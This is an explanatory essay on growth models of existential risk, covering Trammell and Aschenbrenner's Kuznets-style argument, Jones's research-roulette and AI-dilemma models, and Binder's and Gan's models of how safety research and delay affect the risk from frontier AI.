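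On this path, society sacrifices nothing for safety while the hazard is rising and starts only on the day it peaks. That looks wrong, because spending on such safety has risen from essentially nothing during the same century in which the danger has arguably grown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that sacrifices can begin while the hazard is still rising under a different hazard formula, in which the very first safety measures are extremely effective. This formula changes the early part of the curve but not its long-run behavior.

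### Fast development, restrained use

The model does not support faster adoption, because the danger falls only as the planner uses a shrinking share of what is possible. In 200 years, she would be using about 11 percent of it. The chance of a catastrophe within those 200 years would be about 22 percent on the planner's path and about 94 percent if society used everything possible.

Under full use, faster technological growth would bring catastrophe sooner. If technology grows at 2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 50 percent in about 130 years, compared with about 80 years at 4 percent growth. In this model, growth makes society safer only if policy becomes stricter as people become richer.

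Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by hastening "the day when regulation is severe." They mention that one might read the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as support for the view that x should never be far below 1, and they say their paper gives no reasons for such a view.

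Some readers have drawn that kind of lesson anyway. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, discusses the December 2025 revision and then praises brands that respond to disruption by shipping faster. Shipping is a form of adoption, so a company that releases a hazardous product sooner raises x. In the model, that adds danger on the day of release and doesn't reduce it later.

In the simulation, the planner sets x to 1 today because she wants the consumption, not because full use is safer. Someone who cared only about survival would start restricting use at once. Using 10 percent less of the available technology until the peak would cut the hazard in each of those years by 19 percent and lower X by about 0.007. That is more than half the reduction from the ten-year leap, and it requires no new inventions.

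Patience also substitutes for growth, because a planner with a lower discount rate, ρ, cares more about the future and accepts less danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a permanent increase in technology with an equal proportional cut in ρ, and find effects of comparable size once restrictions are well under way. With the simulation's parameter values, 1 percent more technology eventually lowers the hazard at each date by about 0.2 percent, and a 1 percent cut in ρ lowers it by about 0.8 percent. The technology increase has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

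The paper does, however, advise people who want to lower long-run risk to support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general technological progress. A rule that stops one dangerous use easily meets both conditions, while a rule that slows all of science to prevent the same use probably doesn't.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy draws a more cautious lesson from the same economics. He reasons that if societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer, then safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's lesson, because Clancy compares safety with growth, while they compare fast growth with slow growth and leave the safety policy to the planner.

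### Do richer people pay more for safety?

Clancy says that models in which richer societies give priority to safety "seem consistent with data." For example, the share of American income spent on health rose from about 5 percent in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that this happened because people who already consume a lot gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption in each year.

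Economists also estimate the value of a life from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, often using the higher wages that dangerous jobs pay. With a γ of 1.5, the model predicts that a 1 percent rise in income should raise this value by about 1.75 percent today and by 1.5 percent in the long run. If γ is 1 or less, the long-run increase is only 1 percent.

Studies disagree about how much the value of life rises with income. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (2004) found that it rose 1.5 to 1.7 percent in the United States for each 1 percent rise in income per person, which fits the simulation well. But W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) estimated only 0.5 to 0.7 percent for the United States and about 1 percent across other countries. If those lower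 figures also hold as a whole society grows richer over time, the curvature may be too weak for lasting safety. Costa and Kahn's evidence is closer to the question because it follows one country as it grew, but it covers only 40 years.

The evidence on pollution is also mixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their argument resembles earlier environmental models, especially Nancy Stokey's (1998), in which damage first rises with growth and then falls sharply once people find it worthwhile to act. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger examined several measures of air and water pollution and found that most began to fall before a country's income reached $8,000 per person in the prices of the time.

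Later work weakened this finding. In *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), the economist David Stern argued that the statistics behind the curve were not robust, and that there was little evidence that countries follow a common path as they grow richer. The pattern is more convincing for smoke and dirty rivers, which harm the people who vote on pollution rules, than for carbon dioxide. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose for decades alongside world income. Existential risks are like carbon dioxide in that a country that pays to reduce them shares the benefit with everyone else. They are also harder to learn from, because nobody can tighten the rules after an existential catastrophe.

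Direct spending is low but rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, which was a little over one millionth of world consumption. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo under safety regulations and efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Three centuries ago, the sacrifice was zero, since hardly anyone had the concept of humanity destroying itself. The rise since then fits the theory, but it could also have happened simply because people discovered nuclear physics and became frightened.

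### Thorstad's doubt about the time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept David Thorstad's complaint that writers mostly assert the time of perils. Thorstad has also examined the Kuznets argument. It is one of three arguments for the time of perils that he finds unconvincing, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. Another is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, an idea that the digest traces to Bostrom, Ord and Sagan. According to the digest, nobody has stated that argument precisely.

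The Kuznets argument doesn't have this problem, because the planner never becomes wiser and her preferences never change. She behaves differently only because she is richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft of the argument, and they believe the 2024 model is robust to his criticism.

Their reply gives Thorstad part of what he asked for, a mechanism that could make danger fall, but it can't show that the mechanism is operating. The model replaces a bare assertion about the future with assumptions about α, β, γ and the behavior of governments, which people can at least investigate. But someone who doubts that danger will fall has no reason to change their mind on learning that it would fall under a planner with the right preferences and tools.

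### A world without a planner

No one sets x for the whole world. In a 2024 chapter, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far less about existential risk than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Shulman and Thornley's figures: $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the probability of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less.

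Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate to support their assumption that safety measures have diminishing returns. The spending would take about 0.06 percent of the decade's consumption and remove about 5 percent of the risk. Near full use, that corresponds to a β of at least 87, while their simulation uses a β of 2.

The same estimate is evidence against the idea that real policy resembles the planner's. With a β of 87 and the simulation's other values, she would gain about twenty times as much as she lost by giving up the first 1 percent of consumption today. She would already be giving up between 3 and 4 percent of world consumption, or more than $2 trillion a year, and would have removed most of the hazard. These figures assume that β stays constant as spending grows, which the estimate cannot establish. Even if they are much too high, the planner would still be spending far more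 than Ord's $100 million.

Ben Snodin reviewed the first version of Aschenbrenner's paper in a forum series he wrote with Alex Holness-Tofts. Snodin thought some of the common objections were weak and some rarer ones were strong, and he cautioned against concluding too much from the paper. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, the last post in the series, raises a problem that applies equally to the 2024 model. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, and actual spending on it is unlikely to be optimal because each country bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

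If the planner counts only a quarter of the benefits of safety, as the government of a very large country might, then with the simulation's values she begins to restrict use about 70 years from now instead of 25. The hazard peaks at about 0.45 percent a year, and the probability of survival from today onward is about 30 percent instead of 65.

Yet a ten-year leap forward still lowers X by 0.011, because this planner's policy also depends on how advanced technology is, not on the date. Spending too little on safety is therefore a much stronger objection to the 65 percent figure than to the claim that faster development lowers risk. Faster development would raise risk only if policy fell further behind when technology moved faster.

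Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if policy is not optimal, acceleration may be less beneficial or even harmful, and that a slowdown can lower total risk if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough. They call for research on how real regulation of risky technologies goes wrong. Without that research, the model supports faster development if governments respond to wealth, but it does not show whether real governments do.

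### Danger that wealth doesn't remove

Shulman raised a different objection in a comment on Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post. A country may build dangerous weapons for fear that a rival will conquer it. If countries could settle such conflicts and understood the risks well, he argued, the world could have both high consumption and very little existential risk. If they can't, fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are."

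The objection challenges the central mechanism, in which the planner lowers x because another unit of consumption means little to her. A government in an arms race raises x to protect itself from its rival, and that protection doesn't become less valuable as the country grows richer. The government may even have more to lose. Two rich countries could then each choose a high x to be safe from the other, and together run a risk that neither wants.

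A possible reply to Shulman is that competitors race only while the benefits justify it. In a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) models competitors for whom racing raises consumption, and finds that they eventually stop once they are rich enough. This answers Shulman only if the competitors are racing for consumption. Even then, the outcome in Currie's model is often worse than the one a single planner would choose.

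Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model has a planner with no rivals, so it can't settle whether danger falls as societies grow richer. The model is most persuasive for dangers that people accept in exchange for a better standard of living, such as risky industrial processes and careless biotechnology, and least persuasive for nuclear weapons, the danger its simulation starts with. The nuclear powers are many times richer than they were in 1949, but they still keep their arsenals because they fear one another.

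The mechanism also needs time for people to grow richer and change what they ask of their governments. In an 18-month takeoff, a government would have to notice the new wealth, decide that it wanted more safety and put the restrictions in place before the most dangerous systems arrived. Some recent models of AI development leave the mechanism out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which studies how an AI developer should divide its computing power, gives each unit of service to customers the same weight at every date. It notes that growth would raise the value of safety relative to consumption if a richer society cared less about each extra unit. Gan likewise reports the risk and the value of services without converting one into the other.

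## What if each new advance carries its own danger?

The case for speed has rested so far on state risk, but some danger comes from the act of discovery. Nobody knows for certain what a new pathogen experiment or a more capable AI model will do until somebody runs it, and running it a year earlier doesn't make it less risky.

### Research as Russian roulette

*Life and Growth*, by Charles Jones (2013; final version 2016), presents a simple model of this kind of danger. In the model, each generation makes one decision, whether to do research. Research usually succeeds and raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability, π, it causes a disaster that kills the people who tried it. If a generation does no research, its consumption stays the same and it runs no risk.

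Suppose the disaster would end humanity, and each round of research has a 1 percent chance of causing it. A society that does ten rounds has about a 90 percent chance of surviving, whether they take ten years or ten months. A society that stops after three rounds has a 97 percent chance. Stopping early therefore makes catastrophe less likely, but doing the same rounds faster only changes when it would happen. A society that never stops is certain to meet catastrophe eventually, at any speed, whereas with state risk the stagnant society faced that certainty.

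Whether people want to stop depends on γ, the curvature of utility. In Jones's model, research is worth its danger as long as

ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c),

where ḡ is the growth from one successful round and v(c) is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people grow richer, so at some point the inequality fails and research ends. If γ is below 1, v(c) stays constant, and a society that finds research worthwhile at the start never stops.

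For example, if each round adds 2 percent to consumption and carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, people continue until a period of life is worth about 20 periods of consumption. Jones puts the current American figure at about 6. With a γ of 2, the figure would reach 20 when people were about three times as rich as today. That would take about 55 rounds, with a total risk of about 5 percent.

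As in the planner's model, people become more cautious as they get richer, but here they end research instead of restricting its use. This result depends on the model's assumptions. When Jones lets research also produce life-saving ideas, concern for safety can slow consumption growth (from 4 percent to 1 percent, for example) but never stops it. In their more general model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent halt is optimal only if the parameters take certain exact values.

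### How far to push AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g, set at 10 percent, and carries a hazard δ of ending humanity, so the probability of surviving T years of use is e^(−δT). Jones measures T in years but assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T in effect measures how far society pushes the technology.

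Society should stop using the AI when v(c) equals g/δ. With δ at 1 percent and γ at 1, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it happens after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either value of γ. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up," so these results show only how much the answer depends on δ.

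Speed cancels out of this calculation. If a faster AI doubled both growth and danger per year, g/δ would still be 10. Society would stop at the same level of consumption in half the time, with the same total risk.

Making the technology safer doesn't necessarily lower total risk either. If δ fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with γ at 2, society would keep advancing until it was three times as rich, and total risk would rise from 4.4 percent to 5.3 percent. The people in this model value wealth as well as survival, so they choose to advance further when the technology is safer.

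Jones also considers an AI whose whole danger comes at the moment of adoption. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent even if the AI made consumption infinite overnight. If it also halved the ordinary death rate, they should accept about 30 percent. These figures show how much risk is worth taking. Delay could lower the risk itself only if people found a way to make adoption safer in the meantime, which Jones mentions but does not model.

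### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom's definition of a black ball as a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Bostrom and van der Merwe note in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a version of the argument for general readers, that nobody has yet drawn one.

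Developing technologies faster doesn't make more of them dangerous. If one of the next hundred advances would be catastrophic, a society that develops all hundred will reach it at any speed. Stopping after fifty would give it an even chance of avoiding the catastrophic one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the urn to illustrate transition risk, but a black ball can also create a state risk, because its damage can come after the moment of discovery. If the ball is a recipe for making a deadly virus cheaply, the danger lasts for as long as people know the recipe and somebody might use it.

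Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition," in which policing and global governance are weak and people have many different motives. A society with stronger institutions might survive a technology that would destroy ours, so it matters when that technology is discovered if institutions improve independently of technological progress.

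### When experiments affect one another

The roulette model assumes that each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this with a hazard rate proportional to

A^α × Ȧ^ζ,

leaving safety policy aside for the moment. A is again the level of technology and Ȧ its speed. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how steeply the hazard rises with speed, while α allows later advances to be more or less dangerous than earlier ones. Crossing a small range of technology takes a time proportional to 1/Ȧ, so the risk of crossing it is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed multiplies that risk by 2^(ζ−1).

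| ζ | Hazard per year at double speed | Risk of each advance at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 41% higher | 29% lower |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 41% higher |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

A ζ of 0 means pure state risk. Jones's models have a ζ of 1, and so does the transition risk in Gan's model of AI, where the danger comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down reduces that danger only if somebody uses the extra time to make the next model safer. Even an instantaneous takeoff would leave a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the AI models that start from a 75 percent chance and divide the cumulative hazard evenly between state and transition risk.

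ζ is below 1 when the danger of an experiment depends partly on the calendar. Suppose that laboratories release pathogens only when an earthquake breaks their containment, and that one release is as bad as two. Running two experiments side by side adds little to the danger in any year, and the work finishes in half the time.

ζ is above 1 when simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous. If trouble comes from pairs of new technologies that meet before anyone has tested them together, ten inventions in a year form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the yearly hazard, so ζ is about 2.

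Speed can also overwhelm oversight. Suppose inspectors can review ten experiments a year, and an experiment has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is reviewed and a 0.1 percent chance if it isn't. A program of one hundred experiments then carries a total risk of about 1 percent at any speed up to ten a year. At twenty a year, half the experiments go unreviewed and the total risk is more than 5 percent. A field can therefore behave as if ζ were 1 for years and then become much more dangerous after a modest acceleration, which a formula with a constant ζ can't capture.

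Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a complete halt is always the safest path when all the danger comes from advancing. But if ζ is between 0 and 1, a society that keeps advancing is safer the faster it goes. A slower society still makes every dangerous advance eventually, and it runs more risk on each one.

### The safest speed

Most dangerous technologies carry both kinds of risk. Suppose society has to cross 100 units of technology before it is safe, and it travels at v units a year. What it already has poses a hazard of 0.4 percent a year. Advancing adds 0.1 percent a year multiplied by v², so ζ is 2. Each unit takes 1/v years to cross, which gives a cumulative risk of

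X = 100 × (0.004/v + 0.001v).

| Speed, v | Years to cross | Hazard per year | X from state risk | X from transition risk | Total X | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.425% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 4 | 25 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 6.8% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 57% |

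To find the safest speed, take the derivative of the bracket and set it to zero:

−0.004/v² + 0.001 = 0, so v = √(0.004/0.001) = 2.

At this speed the two sources contribute equally to the risk. Lingering is the greater danger at lower speeds, and haste is the greater danger at higher ones. If the advances in the second half of the passage were four times as dangerous, the safest speed there would fall to 1, so society should slow down as it reached them.

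The example has a safest speed only because ζ is above 1. If ζ were 1, the transition risk would add 0.1 to X at every speed, so going faster would always lower X, though by less and less.

In the revised paper of December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the safest speed is positive whenever there is any state risk. This is because the state-risk term in the formula grows without limit as v approaches zero, however small the state hazard is.

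The safest speed can be above zero and still be very slow. If the state hazard were a hundredth as large, 0.004 percent a year, the safest speed would be 0.2. The crossing would take 500 years and carry a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 percent at a speed of 2. A society moving at 2 would minimize its risk by slowing down by 90 percent. If it stopped altogether, it would take about 1,000 years to accumulate as much risk as the safest crossing carries.

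In the example, slowing down is safer for any society moving faster than the safest speed, and knowing that this speed is above zero does not tell us whether we are exceeding it. So 2PM, which quotes the claim, is not justified in concluding from it that slower progress becomes safer only under "extremely narrow conditions." Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the safest speed "may easily be high," which is possible, but it depends on the ratio between two hazards that nobody has measured for technology as a whole.

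### What a safety policy changes

So far the society in these examples has not reacted to danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner who chooses how much technology to use also sees the hazard rise when growth speeds up. Safety becomes more valuable to her, so she lowers x, the share in use. Once she is restricting use, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1),

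where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to x. With their usual values, a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

For example, if ζ is 2 and the speed doubles, then without a policy response the yearly hazard would quadruple and the risk of each advance would double. The planner responds by cutting x by 43 percent, which limits the rise in the yearly hazard to 32 percent. Since each advance now takes half the time, its risk is about a third lower than before the speedup. But consumption is 43 percent lower for as long as the faster pace lasts, and it is hard to imagine a government asking that of its citizens.

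A higher γ makes the threshold stricter because consumption becomes more valuable faster as people give it up. The planner therefore cuts consumption only a little before the loss outweighs the gain in safety. When γ is 3, the threshold is 2.

At least in their simulation, the threshold also relaxes too late to help now. The planner does not start restricting use for another 25 years, and the threshold stays at 1 until she does.

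Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect of policy, because it assumes that simultaneous experiments can share safety effort. Suppose two experiments each pose a danger that society can halve by giving up half its consumption. Society must make that sacrifice for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but only for one if they happen together. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for signs of a new disease, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. It is wrong for the safety equipment inside each laboratory, because two laboratories need two sets. The overworked inspectors in the earlier example can't be shared either.

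The authors call this part of their paper "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. The threshold of 5 is best read as showing that policy can matter a great deal, because the size of the effect comes largely from an assumption that fits only some safety measures.

### What evidence could show which case holds?

The natural way to estimate ζ is to compare accidents per experiment, not per year, across laboratories that do the same type of work at different speeds. If busy and quiet laboratories have the same accident rate per experiment, ζ is close to 1, and if the busy ones have a higher rate, ζ is above 1. The type of work has to be the same because newer experiments may be more dangerous at any speed.

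The history of economic growth is of little use for predicting how a change in the rate of technological growth would affect the hazard, because that rate has hardly changed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, anyone who thinks the hazard has risen must attribute the rise to each proportional advance becoming more dangerous.

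Halts in research give better evidence of how much of the danger is state risk, which comes from the technology people already have. That risk continues after research stops, while the danger from making new advances ends. For example, the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War came from arsenals and warning systems in routine operation, so halting weapons research alone would not have prevented them.

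All of this evidence concerns accidents small enough to survive, and existential catastrophes may not follow the same pattern. Past accident rates can also mislead. Until the program in the inspector example passes ten experiments a year, its record doesn't show that the next acceleration will be dangerous. A more useful measure would be how close the inspectors are to their limit. For AI, one could track whether developers and outside evaluators spend less time testing each new model as releases come closer together.

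## What if protection takes time to build?

Safety researchers need years to understand a new technology, and legislatures need years to write rules for it. If this work depends on how much time passes and not on how far the technology has advanced, a society that advances slowly will have better protection by the time it reaches each dangerous level. This is the strongest case for slowing down. In the simple model of state risk, extra time only adds exposure, but here it also improves protection, so slowing down can raise or lower total risk.

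### Protection on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of their own in which speed is fatal. The hazard rate is

δ = A_t × (1 + t)^(−2),

where A_t is the level of technology at time t. More advanced technology is always more dangerous in this example. The second factor stands for policies and tools that make the world steadily safer, on a schedule that faster technology does nothing to bring forward.

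Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and adding it up over all time gives a cumulative risk X of 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. If k is 0.5, X is 2, and society has a 14 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If k is 1 or more, X is infinite, so raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the catastrophe certain.

People on the fast path might not notice the problem, because a falling accident rate would reassure them. With k at 1.5, the hazard still falls in every period, but only in proportion to 1/√(1 + t). That is too slow to keep X finite, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

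In this model, stagnation gives a better chance of survival than any path where technology advances. If technology stayed at its starting level of 1, X would be 1 and the chance of survival would be 37 percent. The hazard would keep falling after the halt because the protective work would continue.

The example is as extreme as the planner model, in which policy responds at once to every gain in wealth. Real protection is somewhere in between, and nuclear history has examples of both. The first nuclear test took place in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, and diplomats could hardly have had it ready in 1946 just because the physicists had worked twice as fast. By contrast, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis showed them they needed one, and they would probably have set it up ten years later if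 the crisis had come ten years later.

The example also requires protection to stay on schedule during the slowdown. If a whole economy grows more slowly, it will have less tax money for inspectors and worse instruments for safety researchers, so protection will probably slow down too. The example better fits a narrow restriction that holds back a dangerous technology while work on its safety continues.

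### Waiting for a safer launch

How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast protection improves and how dangerous the wait is. Damon Binder compared these two factors in a 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligent AI system. Gan credits Binder and Bostrom with the condition at the center of the newer model.

In Binder's model, society faces a constant background hazard from other sources, such as nuclear war. Society can launch the system at any time, which either ends all danger or kills everyone. Safety research gradually raises p, the probability that the launch goes well. The chance of a good outcome is p at the time of launch multiplied by the chance of surviving until then. Waiting therefore improves the odds as long as p's annual percentage growth is higher than the annual rate of the background hazard.

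Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch then depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk of a launch.

| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Best time to launch | Risk of the launch at that time | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | In about 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1% | In about 170 years | 9% | 77% |
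| 0.1% or less | Now | 50% | 50% |

In the first two rows, a society that launched immediately would miss a large improvement in its odds. In the last row, waiting doesn't improve the odds, because the background hazard adds risk as fast as research removes it. Binder points out that if the background hazard is constant, society should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system remains.

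In the model, a government that feared a 1 percent chance of its own destruction each year would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9 percent, even if humanity would do better to wait until it was about 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk. For example, a technique that cut the launch risk from 15 percent to 8 percent might persuade that government to launch decades too early.

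### Safety knowledge as a stock

Binder puts all the danger of the new technology into a single moment. Gan spreads it over the whole takeoff. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, advancing its models and doing safety research. The safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard rate becomes

[h(F) + k(F) × (the speed at which F rises)] × e^(−S).

The bracketed term is the sum of state and transition risk at capability level F. The last factor shrinks both by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard of every model the company has now or builds later.

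In the main scenario, S grows by 0.086 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. Each month of this growth cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, which halves it in about eight months. The rate is the same whatever the company's current models can do, so protection depends on how much time has passed, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

Suppose the company stops advancing for a short time, dt, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Let w be the hazard rate while it stands still, which consists only of state risk. Waiting adds w × dt to cumulative risk. Let m be the monthly rate of learning and R the cumulative hazard still ahead. The knowledge gained while waiting shrinks everything ahead by a fraction m × dt, which saves m × R × dt. The delay lowers total risk if

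m × R > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, R is 1.386 (a 75 percent chance of catastrophe) and w is 0.00235. The left side is 0.119, about 50 times the right side, so even research one fortieth as productive would justify a short delay. The early models are fairly safe and the later ones are extremely dangerous, so a company could stay at the starting hazard for 49 years before it accumulated as much risk as it faces in the rest of the scenario.

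The test requires R to be large compared with w, so protection that improves with time is not enough by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a case in which the state hazard is the same at every capability level and there is no transition risk. Safety knowledge accumulates steadily, but slowing down still raises total risk because the company spends longer exposed to the existing danger and there is no greater danger ahead for the knowledge to reduce. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on the danger rising, which is also why people want to slow down.

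As a company approaches the most dangerous models, w rises and R shrinks, so delay can start to fail the same test. In the scenario, this happens at month 15.9 of an 18-month takeoff.

### What a year of learning is worth

Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month delay at the start, with safety research continuing as usual and the company's computing power held constant. A year of learning multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, which cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, for a new total of 0.511, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 40 percent.

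A second year would lower it to about 18 percent and a third to about 8 percent. Each additional year helps less but never does harm in this setup, because the growing knowledge also reduces the background hazard faced while waiting. In Binder's model, safety research doesn't reduce that hazard, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, keeping the probability of catastrophe without the delay at 75 percent.

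| Learning rate | Later hazard removed per month | Probability of catastrophe after a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% |
| A quarter of Gan's | 2.1% | 67% |
| Half of Gan's | 4.2% | 57% |
| Gan's | 8.3% | 40% |
| Twice Gan's | 15.8% | 17% |

A year's delay loses less than 1 percentage point if it is wasted and gains 35 if it is productive. If the only possibilities were learning at Gan's rate and not learning, a 2 percent chance of learning at Gan's rate would be enough to make the year worthwhile. This is a strong argument for an early delay, though the calculation covers only this one danger and leaves out any rival who might use the year to catch up.

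The formula optimistically assumes that enough knowledge can remove nearly all of the hazard. If a fifth of the hazard would remain no matter how much research was done, the same year of learning would leave a 50 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, and further delay could never lower it below about 24 percent.

### Where the 40 percent comes from

The 75 and 40 percent figures both come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The 40 percent is the project's judgment of the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's danger and the government caps it. Gan represented that system as a 12-month delay and then solved for the learning rate that would produce 40 percent, which was 0.086. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore not a finding about safety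 research.

If the AI Futures Project had put the remaining risk at 60 percent, the same procedure would have given a learning rate of about 0.037. The step from a system of caps to a year of learning is also questionable, because a cap might lower risk by stopping a company from releasing its worst model, even if researchers learned nothing in the meantime. In that case, the fitted rate would include safety that came from the cap and not from research. Gan calls this step a modeling assumption and the numbers a scenario, not estimates.

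Other estimates of the danger are much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk started at 25 percent, a delay that cut the cumulative hazard in the same proportion would lower it to 10 percent. That reduction is 15 percentage points instead of 35, and it still depends on the same assumed learning rate.

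### When safety research achieves nothing

If researchers learn nothing in the extra time, a lasting limit on research does more harm than a one-year delay at the start, because it prolongs every stage, including the final months, when the models are most dangerous. The initial delay adds exposure only to early models, which are fairly safe.

One rule Gan studies sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. These "compute floors" leave 7.7 percent for advancing the technology, compared with 50 percent at full speed, and lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. Gan proves that any constant limit of this kind raises the total risk when research produces no knowledge, as long as there is some state risk. The same is true when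 research produces very little knowledge.

The size of the increase depends on where the extra time falls. With a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed, the floors add only 1.7 points. A different rule, which requires companies to do their research with AI models that are 21 months old, raises the probability by 16.8 points. It slows progress most near the end, when new models are improving fastest. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing development, leaves the risk unchanged if the research fails.

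The floors reduce risk much more when safety research is more productive. At Gan's learning rate, they lower the probability of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, partly because they also raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. At a quarter of that rate, they still lower it by about 15 points, but at a hundredth, they raise it by 4.6. So the floors can help even if research is much less productive than Gan assumes, but not if it achieves almost nothing.

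A direct cap on danger depends more on productive research. Suppose a regulator requires the hazard rate to stay below 4.9 percent a month, and companies comply by slowing down whenever they reach the cap. At Gan's learning rate, the cap causes a year of delay and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 65 percent. At a quarter of that rate, it causes more than four years of delay and raises the probability to 95 percent. The probability rises because companies spend years just below the cap while they wait for knowledge that comes too slowly. They never break the rule, so a regulator who watched only the monthly hazard would think the policy was working.

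That comparison assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, whether research is strong or weak. In a second comparison, Gan holds the underlying dangers fixed and lets the risk at full speed rise as research gets weaker. At a quarter of the usual learning rate, the cap still raises the risk, but only from 97.9 to 98.6 percent. At half the usual rate, the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the cap helps.

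### Can more effort replace more time?

A society that wants protection could spend more on safety instead of slowing down. It needs to slow down only if extra effort is a poor substitute for time, which is often the case. For example, adding more inspectors won't shorten a study that has to track a drug's side effects for nine years.

Gan builds a limit of this kind into the model. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. If a company puts all of its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, it learns only 2.74 times as fast. The time needed to halve the hazard then falls from eight months to 2.9 months.

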